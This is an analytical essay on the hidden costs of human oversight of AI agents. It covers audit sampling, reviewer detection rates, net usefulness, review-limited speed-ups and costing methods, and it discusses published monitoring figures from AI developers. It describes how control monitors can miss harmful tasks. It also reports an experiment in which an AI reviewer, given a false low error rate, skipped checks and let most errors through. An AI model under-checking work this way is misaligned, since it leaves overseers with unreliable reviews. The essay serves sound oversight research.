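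If reliable reviewers check k randomly chosen items and find nothing wrong, the firm can be 95% confident that the true share of bad items is below 1 − 0.05^(1/k), or roughly 3/k. *Counting the Bandages* gives an example in which it takes 352 clean drafts to show that an AI's error rate is below about 0.85%. The example firm would need 2,995 clean reviews, or 15 days' worth, to show that fewer than 1 task in 1,000 is bad. Tasks selected by a monitor wouldn't count toward this total, because they aren't a random sample.

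How strong this evidence is also depends on the detection rate. If reviewers notice only half of the bad items, the firm needs 5,990 clean reviews, which take about 1,000 hours. At the 13.6% rate from Anthropic's trial, it needs about 22,000 reviews, or 110 days' worth. If the firm doesn't know the detection rate, it can't tell how strong the evidence from a clean record is.

Reviewers' catch rate can be measured by planting known errors, which both Evans and colleagues and Mitchell and colleagues suggest doing routinely. If the true rate is near 50%, the firm would need about 96 planted tasks to measure it to within 10 percentage points. At 10 minutes each, these would take 16 hours to review, about half of one day's total reviewing time, so the firm would have to spread them out. Planting one in every 100 reviews would take 48 days and still make bad items 11 times as common as usual, so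 reviewers might notice more of them than they normally would.

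## What costs do usefulness scores leave out?

The simplest usefulness score divides the share of tasks an agent completes with safeguards by the share it completes without them. Suppose the example firm's agents complete 90% of their tasks without safeguards and 88% with them. The score is 88 ÷ 90, or about 98%. It would be the same if the firm had to hire hundreds of reviewers to run the safeguards, because the calculation doesn't include their time.

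### Usefulness after review time

To subtract review time, the firm needs to know what a completed task is worth. Suppose each one saves its staff 30 minutes. Without safeguards, agents complete 9,000 tasks a day and save 270,000 minutes. With safeguards, they complete 8,800 and save 264,000. The share of the original value that remains after paying for review is

net usefulness = (c₁ × b − e × t) / (c₀ × b),

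where c₁ and c₀ are the shares of tasks completed with and without safeguards, b is the minutes saved by each completed task, e is the review share and t is the mean review time.

| Review share | Minutes per review | Review minutes a day | Usefulness score | Net usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 | 2,000 | 98% | 97% |
| 2% | 90 | 18,000 | 98% | 91% |
| 20% | 90 | 180,000 | 98% | 31% |

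In the last row, the firm needs 600 reviewers, who use more than two thirds of the time the agents save. If it reviewed more than about 29% of tasks at 90 minutes each, review would take more time than the agents save, but the score would still be 98%.

The score can also rank safeguards in the wrong order. Suppose the firm instead restricts what its agents can do, so that they complete only 80% of tasks but only 2% of tasks need a 10-minute review. The score falls to 89%, but net usefulness is 88%. A team that looked only at the scores would prefer the safeguards in the last row of the table, whose net usefulness is 31%.

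In these figures, a reviewer's minute counts the same as a minute saved for other staff. If reviewers earn twice as much, each review minute counts double, and the 91% in the middle row falls to 84%. The firm should also subtract only the review time that the safeguards add. If it would check 2% of tasks for quality anyway, it should leave out the time those checks take.

### Delay, false alarms and tasks no longer attempted

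Net usefulness still leaves out delay. An evaluation usually counts a task as completed whether the result is ready in ten minutes or the next morning. Suppose the firm uses blocking review, and every reviewed task finishes too late to be useful. At a 2% review share, the firm loses at most 6,000 minutes of value a day, or about 2% of the original 270,000. At 20%, it could lose 60,000 minutes, or 22%, not counting other tasks that depend on the late ones.

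Average time savings can hide this kind of loss. *Queue &amp; AI* (2026) models work in which AI shortens the first draft, but human reviewers miss some errors that have to be corrected later. In the model, the typical task can get faster while overall waiting times rise sharply. The paper warns that productivity statistics based on average savings per task can overstate an organisation's gains, because some of the labour has only shifted to rework.

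False alarms take up the time of people who aren't reviewers. If reviewers have to ask colleagues 200 times a day what they wanted the agent to do, and each answer takes 5 minutes, the answers take 1,000 minutes. That adds 50% to the 2,000 minutes spent on review. An evaluation that assumes perfect reviewers also overstates how much work gets completed, because real reviewers reject some acceptable work.

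People may also stop giving agents some tasks because getting approval is too much trouble. Suppose the firm's staff stop assigning 1,000 difficult tasks a day, of which the agents would have completed 700. The agents now complete 8,100 of the remaining 9,000, or 90%. If the firm still compares this rate with the original 90%, its usefulness score rises from 98% to 100%, even though it loses another 21,000 minutes of value a day. A laboratory test with a fixed list of tasks would miss this loss because it runs every task, whether or not anyone would still assign it.

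The score can leave out benefits too. Suppose 1% of completed tasks contain an ordinary mistake that takes 3 hours to fix, and that the safeguards, which include a 10-minute review of 2% of tasks, halve this rate. Fixing mistakes would take 16,200 minutes a day without safeguards and 7,920 with them. After subtracting the time spent on reviews and fixes, the firm keeps slightly more value with the safeguards (254,080 minutes) than without them (253,800).

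### Why keep usefulness and cost as separate scores?

Net usefulness combines several costs, so a firm can't tell from the score alone what to fix. In the table, 90-minute reviews lower it to 91%. A firm with 10-minute reviews would also score 91% if its safeguards cut completion to just under 83%. Faster review would help the firm with 90-minute reviews, while the other firm would benefit from less restrictive safeguards.

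The result also depends on how much time a completed task saves, which varies from firm to firm. If each completed task saved two hours instead of 30 minutes, reviewing 20% of tasks for 90 minutes each would leave 81% of the value, not 31%. To redo the calculation with their own figures, readers need the completion shares and the reviewer hours, not just the 31%.

Nor can time saved for a thousand office workers always make up for the reviewing time of a scarce specialist.

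A usefulness score that leaves out review time is enough for some comparisons. If an evaluation gives every set of safeguards the same audit budget in reviewer minutes, and each uses all of it, subtracting review time lowers every score by the same amount, so it can't change the ranking. If the budget is a share of tasks instead, the ranking can change because review times can differ.

The drawback of separate scores is that people can quote the flattering one by itself. A firm could advertise the 98% and mention the 600 reviewers only in an appendix.

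### Time saved and errors let through

In *Counting the Bandages*, Solomon Lijo, an independent researcher, similarly argues for reporting time and errors separately. The title refers to Frank Gilbreth, an efficiency engineer who tried shaving with two razors at once. This saved him 44 seconds, but then he cut his throat and spent two minutes putting on a bandage.

Lijo imagines two analysts who use AI to draft a one-page brief that would take 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and sends it unchecked after 6 minutes. On what Lijo calls the "stopwatch view", the second analyst has saved more time. On the "ledger view", that analyst has left 28 minutes of work for whoever finds the wrong figures.

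Lijo proposes two measures that together cover both parts of this account:

time saved = 1 − (mean time with AI ÷ mean time without AI)

excess escaped defects = share of finished work with a defect when people use AI − share with a defect when they don't

A defect is anything the task's owner would send back, such as a wrong figure or an invented citation. An auditor checks the finished work from both groups without knowing which group used AI. The excess of defects in the AI group's work is negative if AI helps people catch their own mistakes.

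If AI is faster and lets through no more defects, or slower and no cleaner, the two measures settle the matter. Otherwise, someone has to decide how many minutes a defect is worth. A wrong figure in a board memo costs more than a wrong colour on a slide, so Lijo doesn't choose a price and instead reports the one at which the decision changes:

break-even defect cost = minutes saved per task ÷ excess escaped defects per task.

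Suppose AI saves 18 minutes per task but lets through 3 extra defects per 100 tasks. The firm breaks even if people spend 18 / 0.03 = 600 minutes, or 10 hours, dealing with each escaped defect. If they spend 5 hours, the extra defects add 9 minutes of work per task and the AI still saves 9. If they spend 20 hours, the defects add 36 minutes per task and the firm loses 18.

The same calculation can show whether safeguards are worth their cost. At the example firm, safeguards with 2% review at 10 minutes each reduce the value of an average task from 27 minutes to 26.2. If they prevent one escaped defect per 1,000 tasks, they are worthwhile when a defect costs more than 0.8 / 0.001, or 800 minutes (about 13 hours). With 90-minute reviews, this threshold rises to 40 hours. With 20% review at 90 minutes each, it is 310 hours, although so much review would probably prevent more defects.

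Lijo also calculates a break-even point from an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave management consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and some training in using it took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes per attempt but gave 24.5 more wrong answers per 100 attempts, so using GPT-4 on this task was worthwhile only if each wrong answer lost less than about 47 minutes, and a client who acted on bad advice would probably lose far more than that.

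How researchers average the times also matters. Lijo reanalysed METR's 2025 study of 246 jobs done by 16 experienced programmers and found that AI made them 19% slower by one common average and added 24% to their total hours by another. Lijo recommends comparing total hours, because that is what a manager pays for. AI may also add time after review. When programmers could use AI, they spent an average of 14.9 minutes making the changes that reviewers asked for, compared with 9.7 minutes when they couldn't. The gap could easily be due to chance, but a study that stopped timing at the start of review would have missed it.

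### How much checking is worth doing

Lijo uses a model to explain why work can look faster while taking more time overall. A worker receives an AI draft that contains a defect with probability q and checks it for V minutes. If there is a defect, the chance of finding it is 1 − e^(−V/κ), as in the earlier search formula, where κ is the average time to find one. Repairing a defect takes R minutes, while missing one adds c minutes of work later, often for somebody else.

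The model makes five assumptions:

- A draft has at most one defect that matters.
- The chance of finding it follows the formula above.
- A repaired draft contains no further defects.
- The worker chooses the checking time that minimises total expected minutes, including the later cost of missed defects, based on what they believe the error rate to be.
- The worker decides on the checking time in advance and doesn't stop at the first problem.

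It also ignores false alarms. Under these assumptions, checking is worthwhile only while the chance that a defect remains is above

q† = κ / (c − R).

Suppose a defect takes κ = 5 minutes to find on average, 10 minutes to repair and 600 minutes to deal with if it escapes. Another minute of checking then saves one minute on average when the chance of a remaining defect is q† = 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%. The best checking time is therefore κ × ln(q/q†) when the AI's error rate, q, is above q†, and zero when it is below.

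A worker who knows the true error rate stops checking when the same share of the work is still defective, however good or bad the AI is. If 30% of drafts have a defect, the worker checks each for about 18 minutes, and 0.85% of the finished work is defective. If 10% of drafts have a defect, the worker checks each for about 12 minutes, and the finished work has the same defect rate. A better AI therefore saves checking time but doesn't reduce defects in the finished work until it is good enough to use unchecked. Making drafts easier to check does reduce those defects, because it lowers κ.

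Real reviewers may not reach that constant rate, since people tend to miss a larger share of defects when defects are rare. If κ rises as the AI improves, q† rises with it, and more defects could get through with a better AI. The model also assumes that workers care about costs that fall on other people. A worker who doesn't would check less, even if they knew the exact error rate.

The table compares a worker who knows that 30% of drafts are defective with one who thinks the figure is 3%. Their checking times come from the formulas above.

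| Minutes per draft | Knows the rate is 30% | Believes it is 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | 17.8 | 6.3 |
| Repairs | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| Later cost of escaped defects | 5.1 | 50.8 |
| Total | 25.8 | 59.3 |

The over-trusting worker appears to save 12 minutes a draft, since a clock would record only the time spent on checking and repairs. But this worker lets through ten times as many defects (8.5% instead of 0.85%), and each draft ends up taking 33.5 minutes more. A usefulness score based on finished drafts would be the same for both workers, and a productivity measure based on speed would wrongly favour the over-trusting one.

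Trusting a draft too little wastes less time than trusting it too much. Someone who underestimates the error rate by a factor of m, but still does some checking, wastes κ × (m − 1 − ln m) minutes per draft. If κ is 5 minutes, underestimating the rate tenfold wastes 33.5 minutes, while overestimating it tenfold (m = 0.1) wastes 7.

The exact numbers depend on the formula for finding defects, which may not describe real checking well. But Lijo proves that, if the other assumptions hold, a worker who trusts the AI too much never checks more or lets through fewer defects than one who knows the true rate, whatever the shape of the detection curve.

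Time pressure may have a similar effect even when people know that the AI makes mistakes. *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026) is a small study of people at hackathons, where teams build software against a deadline. Participants who preferred to check AI work in small pieces accepted larger pieces, and checked them less carefully, when time ran short. A tight quota could have the same effect on a firm's reviewers.

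### An experiment with AI reviewers

Lijo tested part of the model by having one AI system check another's work. The drafts were briefs containing nine financial figures, three for each of three companies, and some had one figure deliberately changed. The reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up lines in the companies' official filings, and nine lookups were enough to check every figure. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each error that got through counted as 10 hours. A full check therefore counted as 27 minutes and was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error.

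When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose, but in any one review it nearly always checked either everything or nothing. At a 2% error rate, it checked nothing in three quarters of reviews. At 5%, it checked every figure in 54% of reviews, and at 10% and above it did so in all of them. The model had predicted a gradual increase.

In the main comparison, 12 of the 40 drafts contained a wrong figure. The reviewer caught all 12 when the instructions gave the correct error rate of 30%. When the instructions put the rate at 3%, the reviewer made an average of 7.2 fewer lookups per draft and missed 9 of the 12. By the times given in the instructions, this saved about 21 minutes of checking per draft and caused 135 minutes of later work.

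Warning the AI made little difference. In another 40 reviews, Lijo told it to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of them, it described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing, and wrong figures still got through in 17.5% of the briefs. The problem was a lack of checking rather than poor judgement, because in all three sets of reviews, whenever the AI looked up a line that exposed an error, it corrected it.

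The experiment tested one reviewer model and no people. The model may have been following the arithmetic in its instructions, whereas a person wouldn't normally be told how many minutes an error would waste. The planted errors may also have been easier to find than real ones. Because nine lookups revealed every error, the experiment couldn't test the prediction that a careful reviewer always lets through the same small share.

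A score for correct work can leave out the money and time spent on checking. In a separate comparison, Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote 20 briefs by itself and reviewed 20 written by a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5. Sonnet checked every figure in Haiku's briefs and found nothing to correct. Neither approach let an error through, so both would score 100% for correct briefs. But drafting with Haiku and reviewing with Sonnet cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having Sonnet write alone.

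### The limit that review puts on speed

Published claims about AI and productivity often leave out the time people spend reviewing the AI's work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) tested AI models on work from 44 occupations, such as preparing spreadsheets and presentations. Axios reported that leading models could complete the tasks roughly a hundred times faster than people (*Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work*, 2025). That figure compares an expert's working time with only the model's running time.

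Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated the speed-up when an expert checks the AI's work. On 220 of the tasks, experts took an average of 404 minutes to do the work themselves and 109 minutes to assess a finished piece. If an expert asks the model once, reviews the result and redoes the task whenever it isn't good enough, then

speed-up = H / (M + R + (1 − w) × H),

where H is the expert's time for the whole task, M is the model's running time, R is the review time and w is the win rate, which is how often experts preferred the model's work to a human expert's. For GPT-5, that is 404 / (4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404), or 1.12.

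| Model | Win rate | Speed-up from model time alone | With review, one try | With review, repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

GPT-4o was the fastest model, but using it this way took longer than doing the work without AI. Retrying took longer still, because each new draft needed another 109-minute review and seldom passed.

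Even a perfect model would need 109 minutes of review if an expert had to check every result. At GPT-5's running time, the speed-up could be at most 404 / (4.5 + 109), or about 3.6. A model that finished instantly would raise the limit only to 3.7. Lijo compares this limit with Amdahl's law in computing, under which the part of a job that can't go faster limits the speed-up of the whole job.

Review cost an average of $86 a task, while running GPT-5 cost about 76 cents, based on the published ratios. Counting only the model's cost would leave out 99% of the cost of producing and reviewing a draft.

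The speed-up is between 1.12 and 3.6, depending on what happens to drafts that lose to the expert's. The lower figure is for a firm that redoes them all from scratch. But other experts most often rated GPT-5's losing drafts as acceptable, though weaker than the human version, and only about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If the firm redid only that share of the losing drafts, or about 18% of all drafts, the speed-up would be about 2.2.

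About 3% of the losing drafts, or nearly 2% of all drafts, were catastrophic, such as by giving a wrong diagnosis. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation leaves out the harm from such mistakes. Skipping review would save nearly 400 minutes a task, but the catastrophic drafts alone would cancel that saving if each did harm equivalent to more than about 360 hours of work. The analysis also assumes that reviewers never miss anything.

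The 109 minutes may be a poor estimate of ordinary review time, because it comes from graders who were comparing pieces of work on a task they hadn't graded before. People would probably get faster with practice. The comparison also leaves out any review of the expert's own work. If that review also took 109 minutes, the ceiling would rise from 3.6 to 4.5.

Other omissions make the ceiling too high. The models received detailed instructions, and the calculation doesn't count the time needed to write them. If writing them took 30 minutes, the ceiling would fall to 2.8. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that even perfect automatic checking wouldn't remove this work, because someone who knows whether a result is right still has to work out what to ask for.

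Newer models produce much better work, but the ceiling on the speed-up has hardly changed. A revised version of the paper by Patwardhan and colleagues still uses a review time of 109 minutes. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reported that GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals in 70.9% of comparisons and worked more than 11 times as fast, but gave no new review time. At that speed the model takes less than 37 minutes, so with 109 minutes of review the ceiling is between 2.8 and 3.7. The speed-up from one try would be at least 1.5.

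GPT-5.5 later reached 84.9%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5*. Even if the model ran instantly, trying it once and reviewing the result for 109 minutes would make an expert at most 2.4 times as fast. OpenAI has since released stronger models, but better output cannot raise the speed-up above 3.7 times unless review also becomes shorter or the expert stops checking every result.

Anthropic's *Estimating productivity gains* has a similar gap. The company's model, Claude, estimated that the tasks people brought to it would take about 90 minutes without AI, and that its help cut this by about 80%. Anthropic notes that it couldn't count the time people spent checking the work outside their conversations with Claude. If checking took the same share of the original time as in GDPval (27%), and none of it was already in the estimate, the saving would fall from 80% to 53%. Anthropic later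 halved its forecast of economic gains after also accounting for failed tasks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*.

The 27% figure won't apply everywhere. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026), a paper on using AI in research, points out that the time needed to check an AI's output depends on how new the work is, what evidence is available, how much the checker knows and what would happen if the result were wrong, so nobody can infer that time from the output's length.

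In some work, AI saves a great deal of time even though people spend most of the remaining time on review. *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026) describes how researchers used AI models to settle a mathematical question that had been open for nearly 15 years. They spent longer reviewing the argument than producing it with the models, mainly because the models' explanations had gaps and ambiguities. They still considered the whole process far less work than finding the proof from scratch.

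## What would a complete account of oversight cost contain?

Oversight costs include more than the time spent on reviews. Colleagues give second opinions, engineers maintain the review software, and staff redo good work that a reviewer rejected by mistake. The table lists the main costs, a way to measure each one, and who usually bears it.

| Cost | How to measure it | What it grows with | Who usually bears it |
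|---|---|---|---|
| Active review time | Time a sample, or log time on the review page | Reviews | Review team |
| Second opinions | Log the colleague's minutes separately | Hard cases | The colleague's team |
| Rework after false alarms | Recheck a sample of rejections and time the repeat work | Acceptable tasks rejected | Whoever assigned the task |
| Reserve capacity for busy periods | Subtract review minutes used from minutes available | Reviewers on duty | Review team |
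| Hiring and training | Record recruiters', trainers' and trainees' hours | New reviewers | Review team and recruiters |
| Review tools | Record engineers' hours, including upkeep | Mostly fixed | Engineering |
| Automated checks | Read the computing and storage bills | All tasks, reviewed or not | Computing budget |
| Delay | Record how long tasks wait, and what an hour's wait costs | Blocking reviews | Task owners and customers |
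| Work given up | Compare tasks assigned and completed with and without safeguards | How restrictive the safeguards are | People who wanted the work |

Most of these costs are staff time. For the example firm, a day might look like this:

| Staff time | Minutes a day |
|---|---|
| Active review | 2,000 |
| Reviewers' breaks, meetings and switching between cases | 1,260 |
| Reserve capacity | 100 |
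| Second opinions | 100 |
| Redoing wrongly rejected tasks | 300 |
| Training | 70 |
| Upkeep of review tools | 100 |
| Total | 3,930 |

The first three rows add up to the 56 hours a day that the firm pays its seven reviewers for. Colleagues also give a second opinion 20 times a day, taking 5 minutes each time, and staff redo 10 wrongly rejected tasks a day at 30 minutes each. Training a reviewer takes 80 hours of the trainee's and trainer's time. If reviewers stay for 480 working days, training adds 10 minutes a day per reviewer. The total is nearly twice the active review time.

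The account needs a separate line for delay, because a waiting task doesn't use anybody's time. With a mean delay of 36 minutes, the 200 tasks the firm reviews each day wait a combined 120 hours.

Lost work can outweigh everything in the table. In the earlier example, the firm's safeguards cut output by 200 completed tasks a day, worth 6,000 minutes. Tasks that people stop giving to agents are harder to count because they are never logged. The firm could compare assignments before and after it introduces a safeguard, or ask staff which tasks they no longer give to agents.

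### Fixed costs and costs per review

The cost of second opinions and rework rises with each extra review, but payroll rises in steps. The seven reviewers can handle up to 210 reviews a day at no extra pay, and the 211th requires an eighth person. Nearly all of the reviewers' pay is therefore fixed over a single day, but the firm can change the size of the team over a year, so over that period it should treat their pay as a cost of the reviews.

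Tool upkeep is fixed over both periods. At the example firm, it adds half a minute to each of 200 daily reviews. In a trial with 20 reviews a day, the same upkeep would add 5 minutes to each, so a small trial's average cost per review would overstate that of a large deployment.

Automated checks run on every task, so their cost doesn't depend on how many tasks people review. If a check costs 2 cents, the firm pays $200 a day whether people review 200 tasks or none. Storage is a further cost. Tech Policy Press' *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* gives the example of a bank whose agents sign up new customers. Recording every reasoning step, tool use and exchange between agents would be impractically expensive, and several companies hold parts of the data. Using AI to spot problems as they happen adds computing and engineering costs.

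Some oversight takes place before the agent starts. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, describes "steering", in which people set an agent's task, constraints, permissions and working conditions in advance. An agent needs ordinary instructions anyway, so a firm should count only the extra time that safeguards require. That time can recur when the agent gains new capabilities. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes isolating an agent's tools as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. Some of the meta-work in Anthropic's study of its workforce also belongs in this category.

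The people who choose the safeguards often don't bear the burden of them. If a safety team sets the review rule and counts only its own reviewers' hours, it leaves out the 300 minutes a day that other staff spend redoing good work. A sales team that counts only its lost time might push for less review, while customers bear the harm that review doesn't catch.

### Two established costing methods

Governments use the Standard Cost Model, also known as the Dutch model, to estimate administrative costs such as the paperwork a regulation creates. Its cost parameters, listed in Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy's *Northern Ireland Standard Cost Model Guidance* (2014), include price, tariff, time and quantity. The price of an activity is the time it takes multiplied by an hourly tariff, and the quantity is the number of businesses affected multiplied by how often each must do it. In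 short,

cost = time per case × hourly rate × number of cases.

Suppose the example firm's reviewers cost $30 per paid hour, including overheads. At 10 minutes each, its 200 daily reviews cost $1,000. But the firm pays for 56 hours a day, or $1,680. The other $680 covers breaks, meetings, switching between cases and reserve capacity. An analyst could raise the hourly rate to include this, but would first have to find out what share of their paid time reviewers spend reviewing.

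Choosing an hourly rate can also require research. While HHS, the US health department, was developing guidelines on estimating the effects of regulations, it decided it needed more work on how to value changes in people's use of time and commissioned a separate study. HHS most often has to value the time employees spend on administrative and other tasks at work.

Time-driven activity-based costing, a method from management accounting, starts with the whole payroll. Kaplan and Anderson, in *Time-Driven Activity-Based Costing*, describe a model built on estimates of how long each activity takes, which also reveals how much capacity a department leaves unused. It uses two formulas:

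cost per minute = cost of the staff supplied ÷ minutes they can actually work on the activity

cost of an activity = cost per minute × minutes it takes

In a worked example from Management And Accounting Web, an online accounting resource, 28 employees cost $560,000 a quarter and can supply about 700,000 minutes of work, so each minute costs $0.80. The example firm happens to have the same rate ($1,680 ÷ 2,100 minutes). At that rate, a 10-minute review costs $8, the day's reviews cost $1,600, and the 100 unused minutes cost $80.

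Counting the cost of unused time separately keeps the price of a review steady when demand changes. Under the older form of activity-based costing, staff estimate what percentage of their time each activity takes, and the department divides its whole cost accordingly. In Management And Accounting Web's example, a department assigns 70% of $567,000 to processing orders, 10% to inquiries and 20% to credit checks. The percentages add up to 100, so the price of the work includes the cost of any idle time. If the example firm priced reviews this way, a review would appear to cost $8.40 on a normal day and $16.80 on a day with only 100 reviews. Kaplan and Anderson's method would price it at $8 on both days and report $880 of unused capacity on the slow one.

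The method can also handle reviews of different lengths through what Kaplan and Anderson call time equations. If a reviewer needs 5 minutes to learn the background and 6 seconds per action, and a second opinion takes a colleague 5 minutes, then

staff minutes per review = 5 + 0.1 × actions + 5 × second opinions.

A 50-action task takes 10 minutes to review, or 15 with one second opinion. If tasks grow to 500 actions, the equation gives 55 minutes, so the firm can update its estimate without timing every review again. It should still time a sample of reviews, because reviewers may also have more background to learn for longer tasks.

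Both methods need care when the work is oversight. The firm's reviewers can review for only 300 minutes a day, so six of them would fall behind if they had 2,000 minutes of work a day. A common rule in time-driven costing is to assume that people can use 80–85% of their paid time. At 80%, each reviewer would have 384 minutes a day, and six would seem more than enough.

Unused capacity keeps the queue short, but a manager might also see it as waste to cut. An eighth reviewer at the example firm would add 300 unused minutes, at $240 a day, and cut the mean delay from 36 minutes to 14. Neither formula includes delay or the number of harmful tasks that reviewers catch. If the firm cut its reviews from 10 minutes to 5, the cost of a review would halve under both methods, even if reviewers then missed most of the harmful tasks.

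### A one-page reporting sheet

The sheet below lists these quantities with the example firm's values. The last column separates what the firm measured from what it calculated or assumed.

| Quantity | Example firm | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Decision the sheet informs | Whether to keep reviewing 2% of tasks | Stated by the firm |
| Review share | 2% (200 of 10,000 tasks a day, flagged or not) | Counted |
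| What counts as a task | One assignment to an agent, about 50 actions | Defined |
| Timing | Blocking review | Defined |
| Active minutes per review | Mean 10, median 7, 95th percentile 30 | Timed |
| Reviewer skill | Trained operations staff, all able to judge every type of task | Staff records |
| Active reviewer hours | 33 hours 20 minutes a day | Timed |
| Paid reviewer hours | 56 a day | Payroll |
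| Headcount | 7, enough for 210 reviews a day | Calculated |
| Decision delay, in working time | Median 27 minutes, 95th percentile 98 | Calculated |
| Detection rate | 50% (95% interval 40–60%) | 48 of 96 planted tasks noticed |
| Acceptable tasks rejected | 10 a day | Estimated from rechecks |
| Other staff time | 570 minutes a day | Partly timed |
| Automated checks | 10,000 a day | Counted |
| Completed tasks lost | 200 a day | Compared with a run without safeguards |
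| Tasks no longer assigned | Unknown | Not measured |

The delays are long-run figures for a shared queue with exponentially distributed review times, so the firm should replace them with logged delays when it can. The 95th-percentile delay is more than three times the median, which matters if some tasks have a two-hour deadline.

Because the detection rate has an interval around it, the safety result does too. If the monitor sends 90% of harmful tasks to review, reviewers could be stopping between 36% and 54% of all harmful tasks. Any uncertainty in the monitor's 90% would widen that range. Evaluators who assumed a detection rate should write "assumed" in the last column and show how the result would change at a lower rate.

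A complete account lists prices separately from quantities and dates the list. The example firm's list might have $30 for a paid reviewer hour, $60 for an hour of other staff time and 2 cents for an automated check. A day then costs $1,680 for reviewers, $570 for other staff and $200 for computing, or $2,450 in all. That is almost two and a half times the $1,000 the firm would get by multiplying active review hours by the reviewers' hourly rate. A firm with different wages can apply its own prices to the same quantities. The $2,450 leaves out waiting and lost work, which the firm can price separately if it knows what they are worth.

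### When the ranking depends on the unit

Suppose the example firm is choosing between two new schemes. In the deep scheme, reviewers spend 40 minutes on each of the 100 most suspicious tasks. In the quick scheme, they spend 4 minutes on each of the top 500. The monitor ranks 80% of harmful tasks in the top 100 and 95% in the top 500. Reviewers notice 70% of the harmful tasks they see in the deep scheme and 20% in the quick one.

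| | Deep scheme | Quick scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Review share | 1% | 5% |
| Active reviewer hours a day | 66 hours 40 minutes | 33 hours 20 minutes |
| Reviewers needed | 14 | 7 |
| Mean decision delay | 88 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Harmful tasks stopped | 56% | 19% |

The deep scheme reviews a smaller share of tasks, while the quick scheme takes fewer reviewer hours and causes less delay. A control evaluation with an audit budget of 2% of tasks would rule out the quick scheme, and one with a budget of 40 reviewer hours a day would rule out the deep scheme.

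The better choice depends on the number of harmful tasks and how much damage they do. With 10 harmful tasks a day, the deep scheme stops 3.7 more of them with an extra 2,000 minutes of review, or about 9 hours per additional task stopped. With only one harmful task a day, stopping each additional task takes about 90 hours. Lijo's break-even defect cost works the same way, and the firm could compare these hours with the damage an escaped defect does.

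Differences in pay could also reverse the ranking by monetary cost. If the quick scheme needed senior engineers at $100 an hour and the deep scheme could use staff at $30 an hour, active review would cost $3,333 under the quick scheme and $2,000 under the deep scheme, even though the deep scheme would take twice as many hours.

### What developers disclose

In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on how it oversees the agents working on its own systems. It measures coverage (the share of agents' actions that pass through a monitor), review latency and escalation rate. According to *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a Korean summary from PyTorchKR, coverage in August was 100%, the system blocked 0.002% of actions, and people did about 50 reviews a week. About 30,000 agents were active at once on the company's most-used internal platform alone.

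These figures would fill only part of the reporting sheet. Coverage of 100% means that software checked everything, so it belongs on the line for automated checks, and people may still have reviewed only a tiny share. The count of 50 weekly reviews doesn't show how much time they take, which would be 8 hours and 20 minutes a week at 10 minutes each, or 75 hours at 90 minutes each. At the given blocking rate, the example firm would stop 10 of its 500,000 daily actions, but the cost of those blocks depends on how many were mistakes. Latency measures decision delay only if it runs until a person decides, since an automated check may take seconds.

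The most important missing quantity is the detection rate. PyTorchKR's summary lists what outsiders would need to verify the oversight figures: the share of known misbehaviour the system detects, and third-party attempts to get past it. Without these, outsiders couldn't distinguish an effective monitor from one that misses nearly everything, because both could have 100% coverage and a low blocking rate.

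Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic published its methods as well as its results so that other leading developers could take the same measurements. This makes later comparisons easier, but the developers would also have to agree on what to count. Wheatley notes that agents can delegate dozens of separate tasks to other agents, so one company might count a single task where another counts dozens.

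In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). This is not necessarily the share of changes that humans reviewed, because steering includes telling an agent what to do and contributing includes writing code. The figure also doesn't measure how much time people spent. Out of 1,000 changes, about 880 would involve a human, which would take about 15 hours at one minute each or 440 hours at half an hour each. Google presented the figure as evidence of how far AI had automated its development, and it is more useful for that than for estimating the cost of oversight.

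OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) includes related measurements of agent use relative to human labour costs and of how researchers spend their time. The data on researchers' time could supply the reviewer hours for the sheet if it separated checking agents' work from other research.

Outside evaluators view Anthropic's monitoring less favourably than the coverage figure might suggest. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the company's August risk report. Their best guess was that the risk from misaligned models was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

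That review was relatively lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report, so they couldn't measure a detection rate themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions. The company has since announced that it will host evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. The evaluators are to monitor measures such as those Anthropic published in September.

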